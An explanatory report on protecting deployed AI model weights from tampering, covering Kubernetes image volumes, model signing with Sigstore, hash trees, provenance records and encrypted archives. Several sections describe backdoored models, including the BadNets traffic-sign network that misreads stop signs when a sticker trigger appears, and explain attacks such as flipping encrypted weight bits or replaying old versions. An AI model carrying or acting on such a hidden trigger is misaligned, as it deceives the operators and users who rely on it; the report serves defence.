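Kubernetes reports the digest of each running container's image in the pod's status, but it originally did not do this for image volumes. An operator who had requested a model by tag could not look up there which weights the node had mounted. *KEP-5365* (2025) adds a field for the image volume's digest. The field arrived as an alpha feature in Kubernetes 1.36, and the project plans to enable it by default in version 1.38. Until then, the simplest way to know which weights a pod is using is to put the digest in the pod specification.

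### How much storage separation saves

A team might have a model with 140 gigabytes of weights and a 10-gigabyte program image that it rebuilds 20 times a year, mostly for security patches. Packaging the weights into every rebuild would add 20 × (140 + 10) = 3,000 gigabytes to the registry over the year, compared with 140 + 20 × 10 = 340 gigabytes if the weights are stored once as a separate artifact.

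Those figures overstate the saving in many cases. A registry stores each layer under its digest, so it keeps only one copy of a layer that is identical across 20 images. A team that puts the weights in their own layer and leaves it unchanged therefore also stores about 340 gigabytes. The program images share layers too. If each rebuild changes only 2 of the 10 gigabytes, the total falls to 140 + 10 + 19 × 2 = 188 gigabytes, with or without a separate artifact.

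Sharing fails when the layer's bytes change even though the weights do not. An ordinary image layer is an archive that records file names and modification times alongside the files' contents. If a build downloads the weights again, the times can differ, and the registry then treats the 140-gigabyte layer as new. Docker avoided this in its artifact format by storing each model file raw, without names or times, so that identical files always produce identical layers. The format also omits compression, which barely shrinks weights. In robcronin's tests, gzip, a common compression method, left the 4.9-gigabyte weight file almost the same size but cut the system software by more than half.

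Build time may matter more than disk space. KAITO reports that separating the weights cut the build for Falcon-40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, from nearly two hours to minutes. At 20 rebuilds a year, that saves somewhat less than 40 hours of machine time. Faster builds also get urgent security patches to the servers sooner.

### Size limits and start-up delays

Very large models can exceed registry size limits. Red Hat writes that most company registries handle images of up to 15 to 20 gigabytes without trouble. It estimates that a ModelCar takes about 15 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 900 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at roughly 511 gigabytes, is about 25 times Red Hat's 20-gigabyte figure. When a model exceeds what a registry accepts, KAITO downloads it directly from Hugging Face instead, and the operator loses the registry's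 access controls and log.

Kliukovkin, who wrote KServe's code for image volumes, measured how long a pod takes to answer its first request under three delivery methods and published the raw data. The test packages contained a tiny real model padded with random data to the size of a language model. The table gives median times in seconds. A "later start" means the node has already run the model once.

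| Method | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
| Image volume | Later | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| ModelCar | First | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
| ModelCar | Later | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Bucket download | First | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Bucket download | Later | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

For the largest package, the first start from an image volume took 76 minutes, about twice as long as a bucket download. The node saves the downloaded layer and then unpacks it, so it writes the data to disk twice. Later starts took under 12 seconds because the node kept its copy, while the bucket method downloaded everything again and took almost 41 minutes. Over two starts on the same node, the image volume is therefore slightly faster, taking 4,597 seconds in total compared with 4,760 for the bucket.

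The absolute times depend on the test machine, which also hosted the registry and the bucket. Its disk transferred about 131 megabytes per second, so a single pass over 140 gigabytes took nearly 18 minutes. Servers for large models usually have much faster disks. The ratio between the methods is more likely to hold on other machines, although Kliukovkin tested only one node and packed each model as a single layer.

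Default settings can cause a slow start to fail. Red Hat notes that KServe by default abandons a deployment that is not ready after ten minutes. The 76-minute and 39-minute starts would both fail unless the operator had raised that time limit. In Kliukovkin's tests, the bucket download of the largest package also ran out of memory, and the system kept stopping it until Kliukovkin quadrupled the memory limit.

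Downloading the image is only part of the delay, because the server program also takes time to start. robcronin timed all-in-one images containing a compressed Llama 3.1 on one A100 graphics processor. With vLLM, downloading and unpacking took 141 seconds and starting the program took 176. Removing compression from the image saved only about 6 seconds. With llama.cpp, a lighter program, the download took 88 seconds and start-up about 5, and removing image compression cut the total from 139 seconds to 102. Each figure is an average of two or three runs, so small differences mean little.

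The speed of a rollback depends on whether the nodes still hold the earlier version. Kliukovkin's figures suggest that delivering it takes seconds if they do and can take more than an hour if they don't. Kubernetes protects a stored image volume from its automatic disk clean-up only while a pod refers to it, so once no pod refers to the earlier version, a node may delete it when space runs short. An operator can have Harbor copy that version to the nodes again in advance, or keep a small pod running that mounts it. After a break-in on the nodes themselves, though, the stored copies are suspect, and the operator should plan for the full download onto clean machines.

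## Signing models so that changes can be detected

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that a popular model in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public download site, did not match its published hash. The site then listed 39 ready-trained models, mostly for recognising images, and each entry normally gave a web address for the weights and a hash to check them against. The entry for the mismatched model, Network in Network, had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the problem.

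The author had changed the hash once, and the earlier one did not match the weights either. Gu and colleagues suggest that the author updated the weights and forgot to update the hash. That is plausible, but the mismatch would look the same if an intruder had changed the weights.

Another 22 entries listed no hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes, but people who downloaded the weights manually could skip that step. An attacker could also avoid a mismatch by editing the Zoo's list to point to a new entry with altered weights and a matching hash. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that model collections require digital signatures, which an attacker cannot forge just by editing a web page.

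### From a folder of files to a signature

OpenSSF published its standard format for model signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format works for models of any size and file type. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder except Git's own records, then signs a manifest of the paths and hashes. It saves the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in one small file, normally called model.sig.

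This file is a detached signature, stored alongside the model without changing the model's own files. A publisher can therefore sign a model that is already in use, and any file-hosting site can distribute the signature.

The tool signs the whole list because separate signatures on each file would let users mix signed files that do not belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could pair the weights of one release with the chat template of another, and both signatures would be valid. With a single signed list, that combination would fail verification.

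To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a small IBM model and deleting its configuration file, after which the check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The check also fails if a file has been added, so it can catch an attacker who adds a chat template without changing the weights.

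The person running the check can tell the tool to ignore certain paths, but the tool will then not detect changes there. Ignoring Git's records is harmless because the model server never loads them, but it would be dangerous to ignore a folder of Python code, which an operator might do just to silence an error.

Signatures would not have shown why the Network in Network weights didn't match their hash, since an author who forgets to update a hash can also forget to sign the new weights. But if Caffe had refused to load weights without a valid signature, the first user to download the new weights would have discovered the mistake.

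### Stored keys and Sigstore

A publisher can keep one private key and sign each release with it. If the key is an ordinary file, an intruder who copies it can sign altered models on any computer for as long as users trust the matching public key. A hardware security module prevents this copying because it is a device that holds the key and signs with it without revealing it. An intruder who controls a connected computer may still be able to request signatures. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main signing tool, the device's PIN can be included in the signing command or stored in a file. Both options are convenient for automated releases, but they expose the PIN to anyone who can read the script or the file.

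Sigstore, the open-source project behind this tool, also offers a method with no long-lived key to steal. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated release job proves its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate also go into a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

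An attacker now has to take over the signer's account or the release job. A GitHub job's identity consists of the repository, the branch and the file that defines the job, so anyone who can change that file on that branch can sign as the project.

| Signing method | What an attacker needs to sign an altered model | What could reveal the false signature |
|---|---|---|
| Private key in a file | A copy of the file | Little, because the attacker can sign elsewhere |
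| Private key in a hardware module | Access to a connected computer, and the PIN | The module's own records, if it keeps them |
| Sigstore with a person's account | Control of the account | An entry in the public log |
| Sigstore with an automated job | Permission to change the job | An entry in the public log, and the job's change history |

The log does not prevent false signatures, and it helps only if someone reads it. Sigstore advises signers to watch for entries under their own identity that they did not make. The time of such an entry also helps with recovery, because the falsely signed model could not have entered service before then.

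Anyone with a suitable account, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the user has to tell the tool which identity to expect. If the user copies that identity from the page that offers the model, an attacker who can edit the page can change both the model and the identity, and the check is no better than the hashes in the Caffe Model Zoo. Stored keys have the same weakness if an attacker can replace the user's copy of the public key.

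### Who signs models

The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed entry for Llama 3.1, a 131-gigabyte model that Meta developed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA got the right weights from Meta.

NVIDIA tells users to download the signature-checking certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled the whole catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can protect themselves by keeping the certificate from an earlier download and investigating if a later one differs.

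IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a named company identity. IBM's *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature that may change. Sigstore labelled version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, released in October 2025, as alpha software.

Google's model hub Kaggle has tried signing each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype and an experiment. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters more for adoption than any technical detail. But the signature can only help detect changes made after the upload. If someone changes the weights before then, or uploads an altered model from a stolen account, the hub will sign the altered files.

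In April 2025, Red Hat still listed integration with hubs like Hugging Face as a hope for the future. Publishers can already put a model.sig file in their folders there, but users have to know that it exists and whose identity to expect. NGC remains the clearest example of a hub that routinely signs models, but it signs only those that NVIDIA publishes. Operators who use open models in 2026 should be prepared to find no publisher's signature. They can compare the files with the publisher's hashes when they download them, then sign the files with their own key so that any later changes can be detected.

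### Where to check a signature

A hub can check a model's signature once, at upload, on behalf of all its users. If the publisher keeps the signing key separate from the upload account, this check stops an attacker who has stolen only the account from uploading a tampered model. It doesn't detect changes made after upload, including those by an intruder inside the hub.

A cluster can next check the signature when it admits a new server. A Kubernetes rule for new pods could require an approved publisher's signature on the model's digest. This check is fast because it reads only the digest and the signature, which take up a few kilobytes. But it doesn't read the weights, so it relies on the node to download exactly the content that matches the digest. Models named by a tag or downloaded at start-up can still change after the check. In 2025, Red Hat described signature checks on models at admission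 as a future possibility.

The most thorough check runs on the server immediately before the model loads. It reads the actual files, so it catches changes made in the registry, during the download or on the server's disk. It also takes the longest, and an intruder with administrator rights on the server can remove it. An operator who can run only one check should still choose this one, because the other two miss changes made after they run.

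### The gap between the check and the load

An intruder can get past even a check on the server if the tool reads the files once to verify them and the server reads them again to load them. Suppose a 140-gigabyte model consists of 28 equal files and the tool takes seven minutes to hash them one after another. The tool finishes the first file after 15 seconds. An intruder who can write to the disk then has more than six and a half minutes to replace that file before the tool reports success, and more time until the server loads it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

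Some operators make the gap much longer by reusing the saved result of a check. If a server verifies its model on Monday and skips the check at every restart that week, an intruder has days to change the files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) warns that saved results can become out of date and are a target for attackers.

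A read-only mount prevents most changes to the files between the hash check and loading. Alternatively, the server can read each file only once and compute the hash from the same bytes it loads into memory. It must then wait for the final verification result before answering any requests.

Two research projects from October 2025 move the check onto the graphics processor that will run the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that copies the weights into the processor's memory and hashes them there. This would detect changes made on disk or during copying, but not changes made in memory after the check. The method covers only the weights, so the configuration, tokenizer and chat template still need an ordinary check.

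When Sentry signs a model, it copies the publisher's private key into the graphics processor's memory. Hardware security modules are designed to prevent such copies. A cautious publisher could compute the hashes with Sentry and sign them elsewhere.

### How long a check takes

The time for a full check is the size of the model divided by the speed at which the computer can read and hash it:

time = size / speed

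*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports that an ordinary computer hashed a one-gibibyte file (about 1.07 gigabytes) in 3.334 seconds, or about 322 megabytes per second. At that speed, hashing a 140-gigabyte model would take a little over seven minutes (140,000 / 322 ≈ 435 seconds), and hashing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 511 gigabytes, would take about 26 minutes.

Speeds vary a good deal between computers and methods:

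| Basis for the speed | Megabytes per second | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Disk in Kliukovkin's start-up tests | 131 | 18 minutes |
| Dhekne's measurement with SHA-256 | 322 | 7 minutes |
| Slowest hash method in Gan and Ghodsi's example | 332 | 7 minutes |
| Spoczynski and Melara's estimate for 10,000 models | 1,400 to 2,800 | 50 to 100 seconds |

The last row comes from an estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours. Spoczynski and Melara also write that hashing a single 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, but at the speeds in the table it would take 36 to 72 seconds. Operators should therefore measure the hashing speed on their own servers.

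Disk speed sometimes limits how fast files can be hashed, as it did in Kliukovkin's tests. The manifest has a separate hash for each file, so a server with fast disks can hash several files at once. Computing the hashes during the download, as Kliukovkin did, avoids reading the files a second time.

A seven-minute check is acceptable for a server that starts once a month, but too slow for a service that needs extra servers within a minute or two to handle a rush of users. Operators of such a service may be tempted to turn the check off.

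### Hash trees

An ordinary hash has to process a file from beginning to end, so changing one byte means rehashing the whole file. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The program divides the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, called the root, remains. The publisher signs the root.

Building the tree for a file of eight blocks requires 15 hashes, eight for the blocks and then four, two and one for the pairs. If the publisher changes one block, the program needs only four new hashes, one for the block and one at each of the three levels above it. Sentry uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, so a 140-gigabyte model has about 17 million blocks, but a change to one of them requires only 26 new hashes.

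A hash tree saves work only when whoever is hashing the model knows which blocks changed. A publisher who fine-tunes two of a model's 40 equally large layers can rehash those 7 gigabytes in about 22 seconds at Dhekne's speed, instead of rehashing all 140. An operator checking for tampering doesn't know which blocks an intruder may have altered and has to read and hash every one, so a hash tree does not reduce the total work of routinely checking stored files.

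Hash trees do help in two other ways. If eight servers each load an eighth of the model, each can check its own part against the signed root, using a few extra hashes from the rest of the tree. At Dhekne's speed, this takes less than a minute. After a failed check, an investigator who has the original tree can follow the mismatched hashes down to the altered blocks and identify which layers the intruder changed.

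### Hashing on graphics processors

Trees also suit graphics processors, which can hash thousands of blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi timed Sentry on five models and compared it with Sigstore's method on the main processor. The largest model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupies 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it in the ordinary way takes up to 26 seconds. On an RTX A6000 workstation graphics card, Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster than Sigstore's method and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

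The 269-fold gain is for SHA-3, which main processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, which most model signatures use, the best gain was 52-fold, on an A100 data-centre processor. This gain is smaller because modern main processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison also favours Sentry because Sigstore's method hashed each model in one long sequence. Spreading a hash tree over the 64 cores of the test machine's main processor would have narrowed the difference.

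If the 52-fold gain also applied to larger models, the seven-minute hash of a 140-gigabyte model would take about eight seconds, plus the time to load the weights. That estimate isn't reliable yet, because the largest model tested was one-sixteenth that size. Sentry also can't check the signatures that NVIDIA and IBM already publish, because the root of a hash tree differs from the ordinary hash of the same file. Publishers would have to issue new signatures.

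Spoczynski and Melara's design, from the chipmaker Intel, handles models too large for one graphics processor by hashing them in pieces. They claim the design would cut the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but their evidence is mostly estimates. Protecting the check itself from tampering depends on a future Intel technology that would extend the main processor's protected area to the graphics processor.

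### Checking the software as well

A model's files can be intact while the software that runs them has changed. Modelstamp, a small Python library that Dhekne released in 2026, checks both the files and the software. When a developer saves a model, Modelstamp records the model's hash and the versions of Python and the packages the model depends on. Before loading the model, it compares this record with the current files and software. If the hash doesn't match, Modelstamp doesn't load the model. By default, a changed package version produces only a warning, since many updates are harmless.

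Dhekne tested Modelstamp with 14 combinations of package versions, and all the results were as intended. The library reported an update of scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and it ignored updates to six unrelated packages. The tests show that Modelstamp follows its rules, but not how often those rules would catch a real problem.

Dhekne also tried eight ways of tampering, and Modelstamp failed to detect four. Without a key, it accepted a new model with a matching new record, and a record with a false description of the model. Modelstamp can protect the record with a secret key, but the same key creates and checks the protection, so every server that can verify a model can also forge a record. Modelstamp accepted such a forgery. With digital signatures, servers hold only the public key, which can't be used to sign records. Modelstamp also accepted an old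 model with its original record, which ordinary signatures don't prevent either.

Modelstamp is a poor fit for large language models. It tracks nine packages, mostly for smaller statistical models, but not PyTorch, which many language models run on, or CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its graphics processors. For an operator who uses containers, it is simpler to sign the deployment record that holds the digests of the server's image and the model.

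### Recording how a model was made

A signature on the finished files does not show how the publisher made them. That history matters because a backdoor can survive further training. Gu and colleagues planted one in a network that recognises American traffic signs and then retrained the network on Swedish signs. It classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary Swedish images correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network with a clean origin, so a developer who tested both on ordinary images would have preferred the one with the backdoor. When the backdoor's trigger appeared in the image, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent.

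Atlas, the 2025 design for recording a model's history, creates a signed record each time someone transforms a model. The record contains hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, details of the software and settings, and the hash of each input's own record. Someone can therefore trace a finished model back through fine-tuning and training to the original data. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, the same records identify the models built from it.

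The company that runs the training could lie in these records, so Atlas runs each step in a protected area of the processor and signs the record with a key created there. The records go into a public log similar to Sigstore's. Before a new step begins, Atlas checks who signed each input's record, whether the protected area ran the expected software, and whether the chain of records is complete.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two small language models and report, as a preliminary result, that it slowed training by less than 8 per cent. They also write that support for graphics processors is still limited, which is a serious gap because large models are trained almost entirely on them. The records can prove which data a developer used, but not whether that data was poisoned.

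### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who approved a file, but it doesn't show that the file is safe. Gu and colleagues built a network that misread more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was on them. On ordinary images, its average accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a clean network. A publisher who ran the usual accuracy tests could have signed the altered network in good faith, and every later signature check would have passed.

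Signatures are most useful for recovery when an operator has many stored copies and doesn't know which ones an intruder has altered. The operator can verify each copy, discard those that fail and restore the newest one that passes, unless the publisher has withdrawn it. This works only if the operator kept the signature with each copy and still has a trustworthy public key.

Detecting changes also requires the signing method to remain secure for as long as the copies exist. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect model signatures. Operators with long-lived archives need a way to sign them again. They should verify each copy while its old signature is still trustworthy, then sign its manifest with a newer method.

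## Encrypting stored models and managing the keys

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies advise organisations to archive an encrypted copy of every release of the AI models they run. The advice is in NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide for organisations that run models developed by someone else. NSA (2024) announced the guide as support for defence companies and owners of national security systems, but most of it would suit any operator.

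The guide recommends that operators keep hashes and encrypted copies in a "tamper-proof location". The hashes, the encryption keys or both should go in a secure vault or a hardware security module, so that nobody can get the keys and the encrypted model from the same place.

The guide lets an operator move only the keys or only the hashes. Moving the keys prevents an intruder in the archive from reading the model, but moving the hashes matters more for detecting tampering. For each release, it is worth recording a hash of the encrypted file, which staff can use to check the archive without handling any keys, and a hash of the original file, which they can use to check a restored model.

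The guide also recommends digital signatures, two-person control over access to the weights, and preparation for automated rollbacks. It suggests encrypting Safetensors files to protect their confidentiality and integrity, but only some kinds of encryption protect integrity.

### What later guidance adds

A second guide, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), covers the data used to train and run AI systems. It names AES-256, the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 256-bit key, as an encryption method and recommends encrypting data during processing as well as in storage and in transit. It separately recommends hashes and signatures for detecting changes, so operators who follow it do not rely on encryption for that.

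In February 2026, the research organisation RAND published a longer list, with 19 controls for model weights, in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). They include encryption in storage and in transit, regular backups, regular checks by hash and signature, and a central inventory of the models in use. None of the 19 deals with managing keys, so an operator who followed only that list could leave the key next to the encrypted file.

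RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has a shorter list of six controls for weights in deployment. The list includes encryption and access restrictions but leaves out the backups and integrity checks, so it is a poor guide for recovering from tampering.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to keep a registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. When recovering from a break-in, investigators could use that registry to see which copies to check.

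### Changing an encrypted file without the key

In counter mode, one of several ways to use AES, the program uses the key to generate a long string of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It flips each bit of the file where the keystream has a 1 and leaves the rest alone. To decrypt the file, it generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

The table follows one weight, 0.5, in a common 16-bit format. The first bit is the sign.

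| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Original weight, 0.5 | 0011 1111 0000 0000 |
| Keystream | 1010 0110 1100 0101 |
| Encrypted weight | 1001 1001 1100 0101 |
| Encrypted weight after an attacker flips the first bit | 0001 1001 1100 0101 |
| Decrypted weight, −0.5 | 1011 1111 0000 0000 |

The attacker has reversed the weight's sign without the key.

An attacker who knows the original weights can replace them with any others of the same length. If a company encrypts its copy of an open model in counter mode, the attacker can compare the encrypted file with the published one, work out the keystream, and use it to encrypt the new weights. An attacker could write Tanveer's backdoor into an encrypted copy of Phi-2 this way.

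Full-disk encryption software usually uses a different mode, XTS, which also doesn't detect tampering. Changing one encrypted bit scrambles a block of 16 bytes, or eight 16-bit weights, so an attacker can damage the model but can't choose the new values.

### How authenticated encryption detects changes

AES-GCM is the most common form of authenticated encryption. It encrypts the file in counter mode and then uses the key to compute a 16-byte tag from the encrypted data. The operator can include extra text when computing the tag, such as the model's name and version number. When a server decrypts the file, it computes the tag again and rejects the file if the two tags differ.

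Each encryption also needs a starting value, called an initialisation vector, and the program must never use the same one twice with the same key. If it does, the keystream repeats, and an attacker may be able to forge tags.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a 140-gigabyte model has to be split into at least three pieces, each with its own authentication tag. Unless the system also checks that the pieces belong together, an attacker could combine pieces from two versions without invalidating any of the tags.

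*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the Safetensors format that deals with both problems. It encrypts each tensor (a named block of weights) with its own random key and initialisation vector. A digital signature protects the file's header, which lists all the tags, so if an attacker moves in a tensor from an older version, it won't match the tag listed there.

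The format also lets a publisher save time by encrypting only some tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them made saving an 8-billion-parameter model about 5 per cent slower, compared with 56 per cent for encrypting them all. But the header has tags only for encrypted tensors, so an attacker could alter the others unnoticed. A publisher who uses this option should also sign a hash of the whole file.

### What an intruder can still do

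Authenticated encryption does not prevent deletion. An intruder who can write to the archive can erase the copies, or encrypt them again with another key and demand a ransom.

The intruder can also replace the current encrypted version with an old one, which is called a replay. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its September model and replaces it in October. If the intruder copies the September file over the October file, the tags are still valid because the company made them. Replay is one form of downgrade attack, in which a system accepts an old version that its publisher has withdrawn. To prevent it, the server needs a way to identify the expected version, such as a hash in the deployment record. If the operator included the version number when computing the tags, a server that supplies the October number when checking them will also reject the September file.

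AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who has the key, including a server that reads the model, can replace the model with an altered one that has valid tags. Modelstamp's secret key has the same weakness, but digital signatures avoid it.

An intruder may not need the key if the server also accepts unencrypted models. The loader that Zhu and colleagues describe treats a file as ordinary Safetensors if the header has no encryption fields, so an intruder could replace the encrypted file with an altered plain one. The loader also finds the key for checking the signature from a reference in the file's header, so an intruder could write a new file that refers to their own key. An operator can prevent both attacks by configuring servers to accept only encrypted files signed with a key from a fixed list.

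Encrypting the stored model would probably not have stopped the replacement at Prime Intellect, because the intruder did not need to read or change the original. Encryption could have helped only if the server program had refused everything except the company's own encrypted files and the intruder had been unable to change that program.

### Envelope encryption

A hardware security module protects keys well, but passing hundreds of gigabytes of weights through it would take far too long. Operators therefore usually use two levels of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts one version of the model, and a master key in the module encrypts the data key. To archive a new version:

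1. The release program generates a random 32-byte data key.
2. It encrypts the model's files with the data key and computes the tags.
3. It sends the data key to the module, which encrypts it with the master key and returns the result, called a wrapped key.
4. The program stores the wrapped key with the encrypted model and deletes the original data key.

To restore that version, a server sends the wrapped key to the module, which decrypts it and returns the data key. The server then decrypts the model and checks the tags. The module handles only 32 bytes each time, and the master key never leaves it. The module can also record every request, so an operator can see who requested the key to an old version and when.

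Because each version has its own data key, a server that receives the key for version 12 cannot read version 11. The *CryptoTensors* design uses a separate data key for every tensor, or 707 keys for a model with 32 billion parameters. The extra information takes up only 178 kilobytes.

However, that design weakens the separation between versions because the server receives the master key and unwraps the data keys itself. An intruder who steals the master key from one server can decrypt every other file that depends on it. A publisher who uses this format should create a different master key for each version.

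### Replacing keys

Operators periodically replace keys, which is called key rotation, so that a stolen key is useful for a shorter period. With envelope encryption, replacing the master key takes little computation, because the module only unwraps each data key with the old master key and wraps it with the new one, leaving the encrypted weights unchanged. An archive of 50 versions of a 140-gigabyte model holds 7 terabytes, but its 50 data keys total only 1,600 bytes.

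Replacing the data keys means encrypting all 7 terabytes again. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, encrypting and saving a 65-gigabyte model took 150 seconds. At that speed, encrypting and saving the archive would take about four and a half hours, plus the time to read and decrypt the old files.

The faster method may not be enough after a theft. If an intruder has copied the master key, the encrypted files and their wrapped keys, the operator can't make those copies unreadable. New data keys would protect only versions that the intruder has not yet copied. If the intruder copied only the encrypted files and wrapped keys, they still can't read the files.

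Rotation can also interfere with a protected archive. *CryptoTensors* files contain their wrapped keys, so replacing those keys changes the file's hash and requires the publisher to sign the header again. Storage that blocks all changes would prevent the update. An operator can avoid this by keeping the wrapped keys in a separate, backed-up file. Otherwise, the operator must keep the old master key for as long as any archived version depends on it.

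### Releasing keys only to approved servers

A password or access token does not show what software a server is running, so an intruder who controls the server can use its credentials to request the key from a key service. Attestation is a stronger test, in which the processor signs a report containing a measurement, essentially a hash, of the software that the server loaded at start-up.

When a server requests a key, the key service sends it a random number so that an intruder cannot reuse an old report. The server returns a report containing this number and a new public key. The service checks that a genuine processor signed the report and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. If all the checks pass, the service encrypts the data key with the server's public key, so that only the program in the processor's protected area can read it.

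In the *CryptoTensors* design, the publisher writes the release rules into the model's signed header. The server sends the header and its own measurements to the key service, which checks the signature before applying the rules. An intruder therefore can't relax the rules by editing the file. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is secure and did not test one.

Attestation complicates software updates because every security patch changes the measurement, so the operator has to approve the new program before any server running it can get a key. A rollback can also fail if the operator restores an old server program that is no longer on the approved list. Keeping old programs on the list avoids that failure but lets an intruder start one with a known security hole. A bug in an approved program also remains a danger, because the key service will give that program the key.

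### Where the weights become readable again

A server has to decrypt the weights to use them. On an ordinary machine, they are then readable in main memory, on the link to the graphics processor and in the graphics processor's memory. The *CryptoTensors* program also keeps each decrypted tensor in main memory to avoid decrypting it again. Tools that write decrypted files to a temporary folder create another readable copy, which may remain on the disk after the server stops.

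*CloakLM* (2026) reports that an intruder on such a machine could copy a 48-gigabyte model over the link to the graphics processor in about 45 seconds. The paper's proposed defence, keeping the link busy, raised the time to more than eight minutes but does not prevent the copying.

Confidential computing, the technology behind attestation, closes much of this gap. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), it protects the weights in the memory of both processors and on the links between them, so the machine's administrator can run a model but not read or alter it. The paper assumes these guarantees hold and measures only their effect on performance.

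Readable copies also exist before encryption, because the training system writes the weights unencrypted and the teams that test or fine-tune the model need them in that form. If someone tampers with a model before the release program encrypts it, the archive will store the altered version.

### What decryption costs

Zhu and colleagues measured how long vLLM took to load models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with and without full encryption. Speed is in tokens per second.

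| Model | Plain load | Encrypted load | Plain speed | Encrypted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 197 | 194 |
| 8 billion | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 116 | 113 |
| 32 billion | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Encryption barely affected the models' speed once they had loaded. The largest model took almost 15 times as long to load with encryption, but the ratio would probably be smaller on a first start. The files were on an ordinary hard disk, which would need several minutes to read 65 gigabytes, so the computer must already have had them in memory. On a first start, reading from the disk would take up much of the loading time with or without encryption.

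The added time, 104 seconds for about 65 gigabytes, is a better guide. At that rate of 1.6 seconds per gigabyte, encryption would add nearly four minutes for a 140-gigabyte model and almost 14 minutes for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of this delay is avoidable. When Zhu and colleagues timed one large tensor, decryption took 14 per cent of the total, and copying data in memory and converting it for Python took the rest.

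Confidential computing also slows models down. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, ran the same models on NVIDIA's B200 graphics processors with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the output of well-configured model servers by about 1 to 3 per cent and slowed training on eight processors by 10 to 13 per cent. With some common software settings, model servers lost 30 to 40 per cent of their output. The encrypted link carried about 10 gigabytes per second to each processor, so transferring a 140-gigabyte model to one processor would take at least 14 seconds. They did not measure attestation or the start-up of the protected machine.

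Frequent loading makes the slowdown much larger. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an older H100 processor that kept switching between three models of 16 to 27 gigabytes. It handled 45 to 70 per cent more requests with the protection off, mainly because encryption slowed each load. The server met a 40-second limit for 70 per cent of requests without protection, compared with 50 per cent with it. A company that loads one model and runs it for weeks will see results closer to Asad and Grunseid's figures.

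Encryption can also use more storage. Encrypting the same file with different keys produces different data, so a registry can no longer keep a single copy. If a team archives an unchanged 140-gigabyte model every month and encrypts it with a new key each time, it stores 1,680 gigabytes in a year instead of 140. The team can avoid this by encrypting each version only once.

### Taking a model out of use

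Encryption can also keep people from running a model. On 28 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that after a security incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal research model, so that its researchers could no longer use it. The company had never intended to release the model.

Deactivating a model stops the running copies, but anyone who can read the stored files could start it again. Encrypting those files prevents this unless the person also has the key. Deleting them would be more certain, but investigators might need to run the model to understand what it did. Encryption has to cover every copy, because someone could still run the model from a single unencrypted copy forgotten on a test server. OpenAI's update does not say who holds the key or whether the company encrypted every copy.

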